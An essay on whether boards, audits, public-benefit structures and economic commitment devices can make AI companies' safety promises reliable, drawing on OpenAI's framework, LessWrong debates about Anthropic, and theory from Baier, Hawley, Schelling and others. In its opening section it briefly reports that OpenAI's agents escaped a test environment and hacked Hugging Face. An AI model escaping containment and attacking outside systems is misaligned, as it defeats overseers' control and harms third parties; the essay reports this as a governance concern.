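# Whether accountability structures can make a company's safety commitments reliable

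## What it means to rely on a company's promise

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents with promises about safety. These describe which dangerous abilities the companies test for, what protections they add when they find one, and when they would hold a model back. The first appeared in 2023, and companies wrote the early ones voluntarily. Other people now make decisions assuming the companies will keep these promises. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends a good deal on accountability structures, which require a company to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

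OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a typical promise. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level opens a new route. The company says it does not release a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and that a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

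This promise had its first serious test in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. The company was responding partly to Astra and partly to a recent incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The tougher safeguards had been theoretical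 until then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

Suppose a hospital's head of security has to decide how urgently to replace old software, and wants to count on OpenAI not releasing a model that could break into it unaided. She would first need to know what OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimized". AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the level of assurance required is very unclear. She would also need some way to learn that a release had broken the rule, even though most of the evidence is inside the company. Finally, she would have to consider who decides, since the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, consists of OpenAI's own leaders. By November, OpenAI was writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this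 group "may" review the company's determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

She would also want to know what OpenAI stands to lose by going ahead anyway, and whether the promise will change by next year, as it has before. OpenAI had once promised to release nothing above "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported, but in April 2025 it rewrote the framework to allow high-risk models with appropriate precautions. It also said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

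Her questions amount to five conditions for relying on a company's promise: the promise is specific, a breach would be visible, whoever checks for breaches is independent of the company, a breach would have serious consequences for the company, and the promise is hard to rewrite.

### Intentions, plans, commitments and duties

Companies' safety documents mix several kinds of statement, often on the same page. A stated intention is what a company says it hopes or means to do, and the company faces no penalty for changing course. For example, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. A plan adds steps and the order in which to take them. The same announcement described moving paused research into more secure computing environments, starting with safety work. Plans are more informative than intentions, but a company can drop a plan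 without wronging anybody.

A company that makes a commitment invites others to rely on what it says it will do. In AI safety, commitments are usually conditional. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, explained this form in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay the model if it does not. The primer's example is a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A company with this commitment would release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice from it, and would store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. This form is attractive because people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. A commitment can also depend on what rivals do. AI Lab Watch suggests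 that when a measure would be costly and useless for one company to take alone, the company should commit to taking it if assured that the others will too.

AI Lab Watch also asks companies to keep explanations of their plans separate from binding commitments. In practice, the wording often makes it unclear which is which. OpenAI's "we do not deploy" is in the present tense, so a strict reader could take it as describing current practice, though most people would hear a promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the companies' statements about halting a release as "commitments" and their statements about oversight as "intentions". If that is a fair description, companies use firmer language about what they will do than about who will check.

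Unlike all of these, a legal duty binds a company even if the company no longer wants it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Such a law can turn a voluntary commitment into a duty, but the company still drafts the text it must obey and can comply easily if that text is vague.

A commitment is credible when outsiders can expect the company to keep it because breaking it would harm the company more than it would help. Even a sincere and specific commitment may not be credible.

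### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish between trusting a company and relying on it, although the two mean much the same in everyday speech. They do so mainly because people react differently when trust fails than when reliance does. Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* gives the classic account. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier observes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On her account, to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will, while mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or self-interest. Baier also imagines shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves. They are relying on the shopkeeper if they keep buying there because they expect the shopkeeper's concern for profits to produce better precautions. They may also trust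 the shopkeeper to want them unharmed.

Much of what people call trust in AI companies is reliance in this sense. For example, someone might expect a company to hold back a dangerous model because a disaster would ruin its business. That person is relying on the company's profit motive and does not need to believe that anyone there is good.

Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, thought that commitment, rather than good will, separates trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities. You can rely on his leftovers, but he does you no wrong on a day when there are none. If you have discussed tomorrow's lunch with him and he knows you are counting on it, you have some right to feel betrayed if he brings nothing to share. On her view,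 to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. Distrust is the same belief without the reliance, as the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains. This account seems to suit companies better than Baier's does, since outsiders can find a company's commitments on its website but cannot observe its motives. It also means that publishing a safety promise changes a company's position, because a developer that never promised to hold anything back may be dangerous but does not betray anyone by going ahead.

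In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley considers whether an organisation can be trustworthy at all, and tentatively concludes that reliability is all we need from organisations. She compares a group's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. The people who design, operate and maintain the machine are responsible for its accuracy, and if they are careless we can resent them, even if we never learn their names, without having to resent the machine. Hawley adds that we need a special notion of trustworthiness for individuals because they have no general obligation to be reliable, whereas we can simply require reliability of our institutions. She limits that last claim to public institutions. AI developers are mostly private companies, so an outsider's right to demand reliability from them would have to come from somewhere else, most obviously the promise itself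 or a statute.

Matthew Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, disagrees with Hawley's conclusion. Organisations can choose their words to mislead, which no machine does. Bennett imagines a resident who has heard that a local factory is polluting the water. She can take the company's word, read the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the water herself. Taking the company's word exposes her to deception in a way that testing does not, and Bennett argues that we need a notion of group trust to make sense of relying on the company's word. For him, trusting a group means thinking well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them.

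The disagreement matters less in practice than it might appear to, because both philosophers would have an outsider look at what the company has undertaken to do and whether it is organised to do it. The useful idea here is a trustworthy counterparty, a party whose promises others can safely act on without knowing its private motives. Hawley would call such a party reliable rather than trustworthy. Reliance has a practical advantage over trust between friends, because checking does not damage it. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and someone who secretly follows a friend home to check on a promise has arguably stopped trusting the friend. But the resident who tests the water and finds it clean has better grounds for relying on the factory than she had before.

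### Accountability

Companies often call themselves accountable, but the word can mean little more than "well-intentioned". Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition also applies to companies.

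The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum must be a particular person or body, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office, not the public at large. The duty to explain may be formal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor must in some sense feel bound by it. An actor free to say whatever it likes, or nothing, is not giving an account. The forum must then be able to question the actor's information and conduct, and to reach a verdict.

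Scholars disagreed about whether the last part, consequences, belonged in the definition. Bovens argues that it does, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information. That possibility is enough, even if no sanction is ever imposed. The sanction can be a fine, a lost job, a veto or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose it. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

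On this definition, transparency falls short of accountability, since an actor can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it. OpenAI's announcements about Astra were unusually detailed and included a 30-minute target for raising alerts about suspicious behaviour. On their own, they still provided only transparency, because no reader could require OpenAI to answer a further question. Bovens's list also omits independence, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a company. A superior counts as a forum, so a committee of executives could satisfy every part of the definition while sharing all the interests of the people it judges.

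### Boards, public benefit corporations and safety frameworks

The board of directors is the main forum, in Bovens's sense, inside a company. Managers answer to the board, which answers to the shareholders who normally elect it. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the managers, so it has real power over a decision to release a model, if it chooses to use it. But directors usually meet only a few times a year and learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. In an ordinary company, nobody in this chain represents the people whom a dangerous product might hurt. Partly for this reason, some AI companies have changed who picks the directors.

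A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The form protects directors who want to give up some profit for that purpose, but making reluctant directors do so is much harder. In the opinion article *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), Cambridge management professor Christopher Marquis describes the form's weaknesses in Delaware, where most US public companies are incorporated. Delaware law does not require a company to measure its public benefit or have it independently assessed. The company must report on its performance every two years, but it need not publish the report. Shareholders can in theory sue a board that neglects the purpose, but outsiders who are harmed have no practical remedy. Marquis also objects that stated purposes such as Anthropic's aim to "maximize positive outcomes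 for humanity in the long run" could justify almost anything. Marquis is campaigning for reform and calls the arrangement ethics-washing. That may be too harsh on companies that adopted it sincerely, though the point about enforcement holds whatever their motives were.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. When METR compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025, it found nine common elements. The core element is a set of capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The others include rules on how often and how thoroughly to test, how to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), what protections a released model needs, and when to halt development or release. All twelve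 policies covered protections on release, some form of accountability, and the procedure for updating the policy. Only nine set conditions for halting a release, and only eight set conditions for halting development. METR checked only whether each element was present, and a policy can mention accountability without naming anyone who could impose a consequence.

People disagree about what would give outsiders good reason to rely on a company's safety commitments. Some hold that reliability has to come from structures that work no matter who is in charge, because leaders change and outsiders cannot see their motives. Others think that the people and their record matter more than any mechanism, because people design the mechanisms, staff them and find ways around them. Still others argue that only outside law can bind a company, because a company can remove any constraint it imposes on itself.

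## The case for structures that work whoever is in charge

People who want safety commitments to rest on structures usually begin with how little an outsider can know about the people who run an AI company. At full strength, their argument runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot observe the motives of a company's leaders.
2. Leaders with good motives still break commitments, because of bias, pressure and tasks that nobody finishes.
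3. Companies replace their leaders, and new leaders may not care about promises they inherit.
4. As AI becomes more powerful, a company stands to gain more by breaking a commitment.
5. Outsiders can reasonably rely on a commitment only if they have grounds that they can check now and that will probably still hold when the commitment matters.
6. Therefore, outsiders can reasonably rely on a company's commitments only if predictable, checkable arrangements would hold the company to them whoever leads it.

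The fifth claim is the easiest to overlook. Holden Karnofsky would probably dispute it, because he puts more weight on people than on mechanisms, and a leader's good record might be reason enough to rely on a company. The conclusion is only that adequate structures are necessary, so outsiders could still have good reason not to rely on a company with elaborate structures. If a company has no adequate structures, the argument implies that outsiders should not rely on it at all, even if they like its leaders.

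### Motives, mistakes and successors

Much of the public argument about these premises took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, posted a long attack on Anthropic there, alleging that its leaders had quietly dropped commitments, told different people different things and lobbied against regulation. Samin urged employees to press for stronger governance, and in the comments hoped for governance that "would not be dependent on trustworthy leadership to work".

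An Anthropic employee answered that Samin had framed many of the accusations unfairly, and that non-public information supported very different conclusions. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot use the non-public information. As another participant complained, such replies amount to asking people to defer to the employee's judgement.

Samin tried to infer the motives of Anthropic's leaders from how their views changed. The leaders gave good-sounding reasons when they changed their minds, Samin argued, but the changes kept moving towards a less responsible company. If they were simply learning about a complicated subject, their views should have moved in both directions, like a random walk. This inference is weaker than it looks, because dishonest leaders, honest leaders who reason in self-serving ways, and clear-headed leaders whose competitors keep getting faster would all produce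 a steady drift. An outsider who sees only the drift cannot tell which kind of leader is behind it, but should be less confident in any of these cases that the next commitment will last.

Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's pretraining team, thought it extremely implausible that the leaders were deceiving their staff in some coordinated way. One reason was that Anthropic employs many people of the kind who had quit OpenAI in protest over such behaviour. Thomas found it much more plausible that the leaders mean well and the company still does things that are bad for its mission, and listed six ways this could happen:

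- Leaders hold mistaken or biased beliefs about what would be best.
- They report things selectively, in ordinary self-serving ways that do not feel like deception from the inside.
- Employees who care less about the mission act without enough oversight.
- Decision-makers never stop to think about some of the consequences.
- People pursue a good goal incompetently.
- People drop tasks for complicated big-organisation reasons, and no one person is clearly at fault.

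Good character does little to prevent most of these. A sincere chief executive can still forget that a policy requires a test every six months. If the company names a person responsible for each test, and someone outside the team asks for the result, they will notice a missed test whatever anyone's motives are. Biased beliefs are harder to deal with, because a checklist doesn't help when everyone who fills it in shares the bias, so the company needs someone who doesn't share it.

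Thomas drew a different lesson from the list, which was that useful questions include who can run which projects well and which dropped tasks an employee could pick up. Those are sensible questions for somebody who works at Anthropic, but an outsider can hardly answer them. Thomas acknowledged this gap in another exchange, about whether owning shares in Anthropic distorts employees' judgement. Thomas admitted to many sources of bias, including a stable high-status job and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, but felt quite sure that the value of the shares contributed only a tiny fraction. Thomas added that readers were "well within your rights to not believe me". Sincere people may have no way of proving their sincerity to strangers.

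Strangers have also been badly wrong about leaders. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. A few months after the collapse, Andy Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a note on the company's published safety views, quoted a member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. This person could barely tell the moral character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's. They objected that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and that even a well-connected observer had no good way to decide whether to trust them. They were not accusing Anthropic's leaders of fraud.

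Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged a broader version of the problem in an August 2026 statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). He described the public's negative view of AI as fundamentally "a crisis of trust", with causes going back decades, and doubted that a glitzy marketing campaign would win that trust back. If people cannot see a company's motives, more announcements that they are good will not help much.

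The premise about successors needs less defence. Someone who relied on OpenAI in 2019 because Amodei and other safety-minded researchers worked there would have lost that reason within about two years, when they left to found Anthropic. Still, turnover explains little of what Samin complained about, since Anthropic's founders were in charge throughout. Turnover matters more for promises that should last for decades than for a promise about next year's model.

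Matuschak objected in 2023 that Anthropic's account of its safety views did not discuss incentives at all, even though the company's founders, funders and employees, and the organisation itself, would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak argued that a claim that they would resist needed an extended justification. Amodei later described one such pressure in a message about seeking investment from Gulf states, which Samin's post quotes. He wrote that the prospect of money in future funding rounds can give investors "some soft power". He said he intended to see how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and to hold firm if investors asked for any. People who favour structures would want something that makes Anthropic hold firm even if he changes his mind.

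It is less clear how many people the incentive premise applies to. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought that almost anyone, however principled, would eventually give in to the greed, hubris and thrill of building superintelligence. Another replied that most people would not, and that the heads of AI companies are fairly exceptional in this respect. Choosing leaders better could achieve a good deal if most people would hold out, but if nearly everyone would give in, structures are the only remedy. Neither participant offered much evidence, and experience with ordinary companies may not settle the question, because few of them have had so much money at stake.

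### Interpersonal and social trust

On this argument, outsiders should rely on arrangements instead of people. Most people already do this all day, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out in his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, so it is less cold or unrealistic than it may sound. Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust. We have interpersonal trust in friends, whose intentions we know something about and expect to shape their actions. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave reliably and predictably, even though we do not know their motives.

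Schneier says that when he flew to the event, he trusted the airline more than the particular pilot, because the airline puts well-trained and well-rested pilots in cockpits on schedule. In a restaurant, he trusts the health codes that the cooks and waiters work under. He thinks the food at a fast-food restaurant that employs teenagers is probably safer than the food at a high-end restaurant, because corporate systems guide everything the teenagers do. The meal stays safe when the staff changes, and the customer doesn't have to judge the people who make it.

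Schneier argues that four things make people behave well: their morals, their concern for their reputation, the law, and security technologies that limit what they can do. Morals and reputation work from person to person and support interpersonal trust, while laws and technologies support social trust and scale much better. You can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town, but nobody could run a global delivery company by relying on friends. He argues that people confuse the two kinds of trust because they use one word for both, and that companies profit from the confusion. He considers a company a service, and says customers make a category error when they think of it as a friend.

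This closely fits the argument for structures, although Schneier argues that government has to supply them. In his examples, reputation and technology are less separate than he suggests. He says Uber made taxi driving safer partly because drivers and passengers compete for star ratings. Star ratings are reputations that a company has turned into a system strangers can use. AI companies' reputations could perhaps become more useful in the same way if somebody recorded every commitment and whether the company had kept it.

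Schneier acknowledges that systems of rules are inflexible, because they have to ignore most of the context, and that they can build in prejudice. He notes that banks now decide on loans by algorithm, where customers once needed a relationship with a banker. A reader of his blog replied that customers rejected by the algorithm no longer have anyone to appeal to. A safety rule that binds every future chief executive has the same drawback, because it also binds a wise one who can see that the rule has become harmful. One contributor to the LessWrong thread thought that Anthropic's leaders had sometimes been right, in hindsight, to do things that safety-minded staff would not have liked. The usual remedy is a procedure for making exceptions, but if it is too easy to use, it gives the discretion back to the leaders.

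A more serious difficulty is that airlines and restaurants are tested constantly, while AI companies have rarely had to decide whether to hold back a model with catastrophic abilities. Astra was the first serious test of OpenAI's promise. Passengers can trust airlines without understanding how the system works because there are so many flights every day and so few end badly. Outsiders cannot judge an AI company's arrangements by their failure rate in the same way. They have to look at the design, or at how the company behaves in rehearsals and on smaller promises, and both are weaker evidence than millions of safe landings.

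### Can a company be reliable?

One commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that to speak of trusting Anthropic or not is "sort of a type error", meaning that the word does not apply to that kind of thing. Anthropic consists of executives, employees, directors, trustees, contractors and investors, who influence different decisions. The commenter allowed that some people are trustworthy in the sense that you can guess from what they say how they will act in a wide variety of situations, but thought that Anthropic definitely did not meet that standard.

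Another participant agreed that anyone who wants to predict a company's behaviour needs to know about its factions and the individuals in them. But they replied that the company still makes decisions, and people can either count on it to do what it says or not. They added that a company might be untrustworthy even if every person in charge is trustworthy, because trustworthiness may not carry over when a group combines its members' views into a decision. The objector seems to have accepted this, answering that there was little to disagree with.

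It is easy to construct a case. Suppose a company has promised to release a model only if its testing was thorough and its safeguards are strong enough. Three honest directors, who all want to keep the promise, look at the evidence and reach these views:

| | Was the testing thorough? | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Does the promise allow release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
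| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the testing and the safeguards separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the company releases the model even though two of its three directors believe that this breaks the promise. If the board votes directly on whether the promise allows release, the company holds the model back. The directors are equally honest in both cases, and the outcome depends entirely on the voting procedure. An outsider who knew every director personally would therefore still need to know how the board votes. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, covers problems like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has a section on aggregating judgements.

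Other critics of Samin's post accepted that a company can be untrustworthy but found the word too coarse. One, who disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim" and asked whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. On this view, a good critique measures a company against a specific standard of behaviour. To support the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI, for example, Samin would have had to compare things like headcount, computing power and executives' time. Samin replied that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole, and that saying so need not mislead anyone.

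The critic's argument is more useful for deciding what to do. A hospital choosing software needs to know which promises are weak, and it can learn little about that from a single verdict on the company. But participants in the thread did suggest some usable standards. One asked whether people should assume that a company will keep its commitments when it has incentives not to, a question that doesn't depend on the company's intent. Another proposed the standard we apply to a person's promises. A company may change course, but it must explain to the people who were promised something why the promise no longer binds it. That standard allows for honest learning, and an outsider can check whether the company has met it.

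### A high-trust market

Some participants thought that critics were holding AI companies to a standard no company could meet in the current race. One commenter conceded that the standard was unrealistic for now but argued that a high-trust market is another possible equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. The commenter said that firms in financial auditing and many safety-critical industries know that their success depends on a reputation for care and honesty, and that breaking trust quickly leads to bankruptcy. If the leading AI companies were that trustworthy, anyone who used a less trustworthy competitor would look deeply irresponsible. The commenter thought the industry was instead stuck in a low-trust equilibrium, in which customers assume they cannot safely share sensitive material with a chatbot, so companies have little reason to prove otherwise.

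An OpenAI employee disagreed that either company was untrustworthy. The employee wrote that the leaders of all the AI companies had changed their views as circumstances changed, and that this made sense in a field where people are still learning. But a high-trust market would still allow leaders to change their views. Auditing standards change too, and auditors keep their reputations by following the current ones.

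Auditing gives the equilibrium claim some support. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron. The damage to its reputation was driving clients away, but prosecutors were also charging the firm with obstructing justice, and auditors need licences to practise. The case suggests that a high-trust market may need law to sustain it.

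AI also differs in who gets hurt. A hospital whose chatbot leaks patient records is harmed directly, so it has a reason to pay for a more careful supplier. A software firm that buys coding help loses nothing if the supplier was careless in testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, unless a disaster follows. So customers could push the market towards high trust on confidentiality long before they do on catastrophic risk.

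### Who checks the checkers?

The reasons not to rely on a chief executive seem to apply equally to the boards, auditors and trustees who check the chief executive. Outsiders cannot observe an auditor's motives either, and auditors also make mistakes, change jobs and come under more pressure as the stakes rise. Adding another checker raises the same problem about that checker, and the series has no obvious end.

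This worry is practical as well as logical. Thomas bought a copy of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. It gives some information about the power of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. One clause seemed to limit what those directors could do on their own. But Thomas worried less about the trustees' formal powers than about how much they knew about AI safety and how engaged they were.

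The best reply is that a structure can be more reliable than the people in it. Engineers have done this with machines. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, describes the internet as an attempt to build a reliable network out of unreliable parts. It works largely because data can take another route when one fails. Schneier is less sure that the same can be done for the integrity of data, but he thinks it is "good enough" for society if most people are trustworthy most of the time.

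Suppose five checkers work independently, and each has only a 30% chance of noticing that a company has broken a safety commitment. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one notices about 83% of the time. False alarms also add up. If each checker wrongly raises the alarm in 5% of cases, the company faces at least one false alarm in about 23% of them. An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry before any penalty.

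The people who raise alarms can be quite poor at it, but the people who run the inquiry and reach a verdict have to be right more than half the time. Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century founder of social choice theory, showed that a majority of independent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided that each is right more than half the time. With eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

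The reliability of an accountability structure depends a lot on how its checks are arranged. Suppose fixing a problem requires an employee to report it, an auditor to confirm it, the board to take it up and the chief executive to comply. If each does so 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 66% of the time. An employee who can also take the problem straight to a regulator or a journalist has another way to get it addressed.

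The people who check a company need not be virtuous if their interests differ from the company's. A journalist gains by exposing a broken promise, and an auditor with a fixed fee and no shares gains little from a risky release. Not every checker needs a superior, because checkers can also check one another. Regulators can inspect auditors, journalists can investigate regulators, and courts can hear complaints about any of them.

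These structures all need independent checkers, but independence is hard to combine with access to evidence. If a company withholds the decisive evidence for half of its breaches, outside checkers who depend on that evidence will miss at least half of the breaches, however many checkers there are. Employees see far more, but they share the company's interests and often its beliefs. The Anthropic employee who disputed Samin's accusations had written down red lines that would be grounds for resigning in protest. Another participant asked whether outsiders should treat the employee's decision to stay as evidence that the leaders had never lied about anything substantial. Outsiders could do so only if they knew what the red lines were and how much the employee could see.

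## What makes a promise costly to break

A company may decide that breaking a promise is worthwhile even when independent checkers would probably catch it. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly with house buyers, governments and kings in mind. They ask what the promiser will want to do when the time comes to act, and what people could arrange beforehand to change that, so nobody has to judge the promiser's character.

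### Giving up the freedom to choose

People can make a promise easier to believe by arranging to be worse off if they break it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this tactic a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" and illustrated it with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

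Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right helps a company make credible promises, since few people would lend to a company they could never take to court. Schelling's most extreme example is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, and both of them look for a way to make that promise binding. They may not find one, because once he is free the prisoner will have every reason to talk, even if he meant the promise when he made it.

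Schelling also saw a weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can go to the third party, threaten to sell for $16,000, and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he should accept, and the buyer loses his advantage. A commitment that someone can waive is therefore reliable only if that person will refuse to waive it.

### Why sincere plans change

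Governments face the kidnapper's problem even when they want only what is best for the public. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will not build dams to protect anyone who does. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best available policy. So they build houses there, and the government builds the dams and levees.

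Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a step that will no longer be best when the time comes to take it. With patents, for example, the prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would do better if anyone could copy it. Time inconsistency does not depend on greed, conflict or short-sightedness. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that Kydland and Prescott showed it arises even in a society of identical households. The government in their account considers the entire future at every step, but it has no mechanism that makes later policymakers weigh how expectations of their choices affected what people did earlier.

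An AI company that promises to hold back dangerous models may get much of the benefit before it has to keep the promise. Safety-minded researchers join, customers sign up, and legislators feel less urgency. Once a dangerous model exists, the company will lose those benefits only if people react to what it does next. Even leaders who meant the promise could then sincerely conclude that releasing the model is best.

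### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if listeners cannot verify it and lying carries no direct penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener does not, and the listener's response affects them both. The speaker in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication can be more informative when their preferences are closer.

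Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the figure. A regulator wants precautions that match the danger exactly, while the company wants them 10 points lighter. Each minds overshooting its target as much as undershooting it. If the regulator took the company's exact figures at face value, the company would report 10 points too low, so the regulator cannot trust them.

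However, the regulator can believe a cruder report. If the company reports "below 70", the regulator sets precautions at 35, the middle of that range, and if it reports "above 70", the regulator sets them at 85. A company whose model is at exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so either report suits it equally well. If its model is safer than that, it prefers 35. If its model is more dangerous, it prefers 85, because 35 would be too light even for the company, so it has no reason to lie in either case. But if the company wants precautions at least 25 points lighter than the regulator does, the regulator can learn nothing from its reports.

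In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), speakers who share all their listeners' interests can reveal everything they know, while those whose interests are directly opposed can convey no information. These results are about what a speaker knows, so they apply only loosely to promises, which are about what the speaker will do. A company might describe its plans accurately today and have different interests next year. To make a promise credible, the company has to put up something it would lose if it broke the promise.

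### Reputation and hostages

The most obvious thing a company can lose by breaking a promise is its reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines how well reputation alone can enforce promises by assuming that courts enforce nothing and that managers place no value on honesty. Customers in the model can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it, but if a firm cheats one of them, all of them find out and stop paying the firm for high quality.

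Even if every customer hears about it, a firm in a fully competitive market will cheat, because its price only just covers its costs and it loses no profit when customers leave. A firm keeps its promise only if the present value of its continuing profit from honest business is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. For example, if honest business earned a firm an extra $10 million a year forever, those profits would be worth $200 million at an interest rate of 5%, and would deter it from cheating for any smaller gain. At 20%, they would be worth only $50 million. A firm that badly needs money now discounts future profits more heavily, so it has less reason to protect its reputation.

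Klein and Leffler call the extra amount that customers pay "protection money". Firms compete for it by spending on things they could not resell, such as an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. These purchases work like collateral, because the firm loses their value if customers leave.

Reputation also works only if a firm expects to keep trading. If everyone knows when the firm will stop, it will cheat in its last period, and customers will refuse to pay for high quality then. The firm then has nothing to protect in the period before, so it would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that reputation can still work if nobody knows the final date. This should worry anyone who relies on the reputation of AI companies, because a company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead, or to make customers'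 opinions unimportant, would reason much like a firm in its last period.

A company can also hand over something valuable in advance. Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure agreements. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to firms that depend on each other. These firms take reciprocal steps to safeguard the relationship, usually alongside investments they cannot reverse or put to another use. An AI company could deposit $500 million with an independent trustee, who would pay it out if the company broke its release rule. The deposit would reduce the temptation to break the rule and could compensate anyone harmed. A company that expected to break the rule would also be reluctant to make the deposit.

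Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), suggests that such safeguards matter most when something unexpected happens and the stakes are great. Complex contracts always have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, and the parties tend to abandon the spirit of cooperation in those conditions. A company's years of keeping inexpensive promises are therefore weak evidence that it will keep an expensive one.

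### The English Crown's debts

Kings are a hard test for this theory because they have great power over the courts. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines how the English Crown became a trusted borrower. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. Charles I later cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. The Stuart kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them, including Chief Justices Coke and Crew.

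A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to protect his reputation. North and Weingast argue that this incentive works in ordinary times but fails when the regime's survival is in doubt. A king who may lose a war cares little about what lenders will charge him in ten years.

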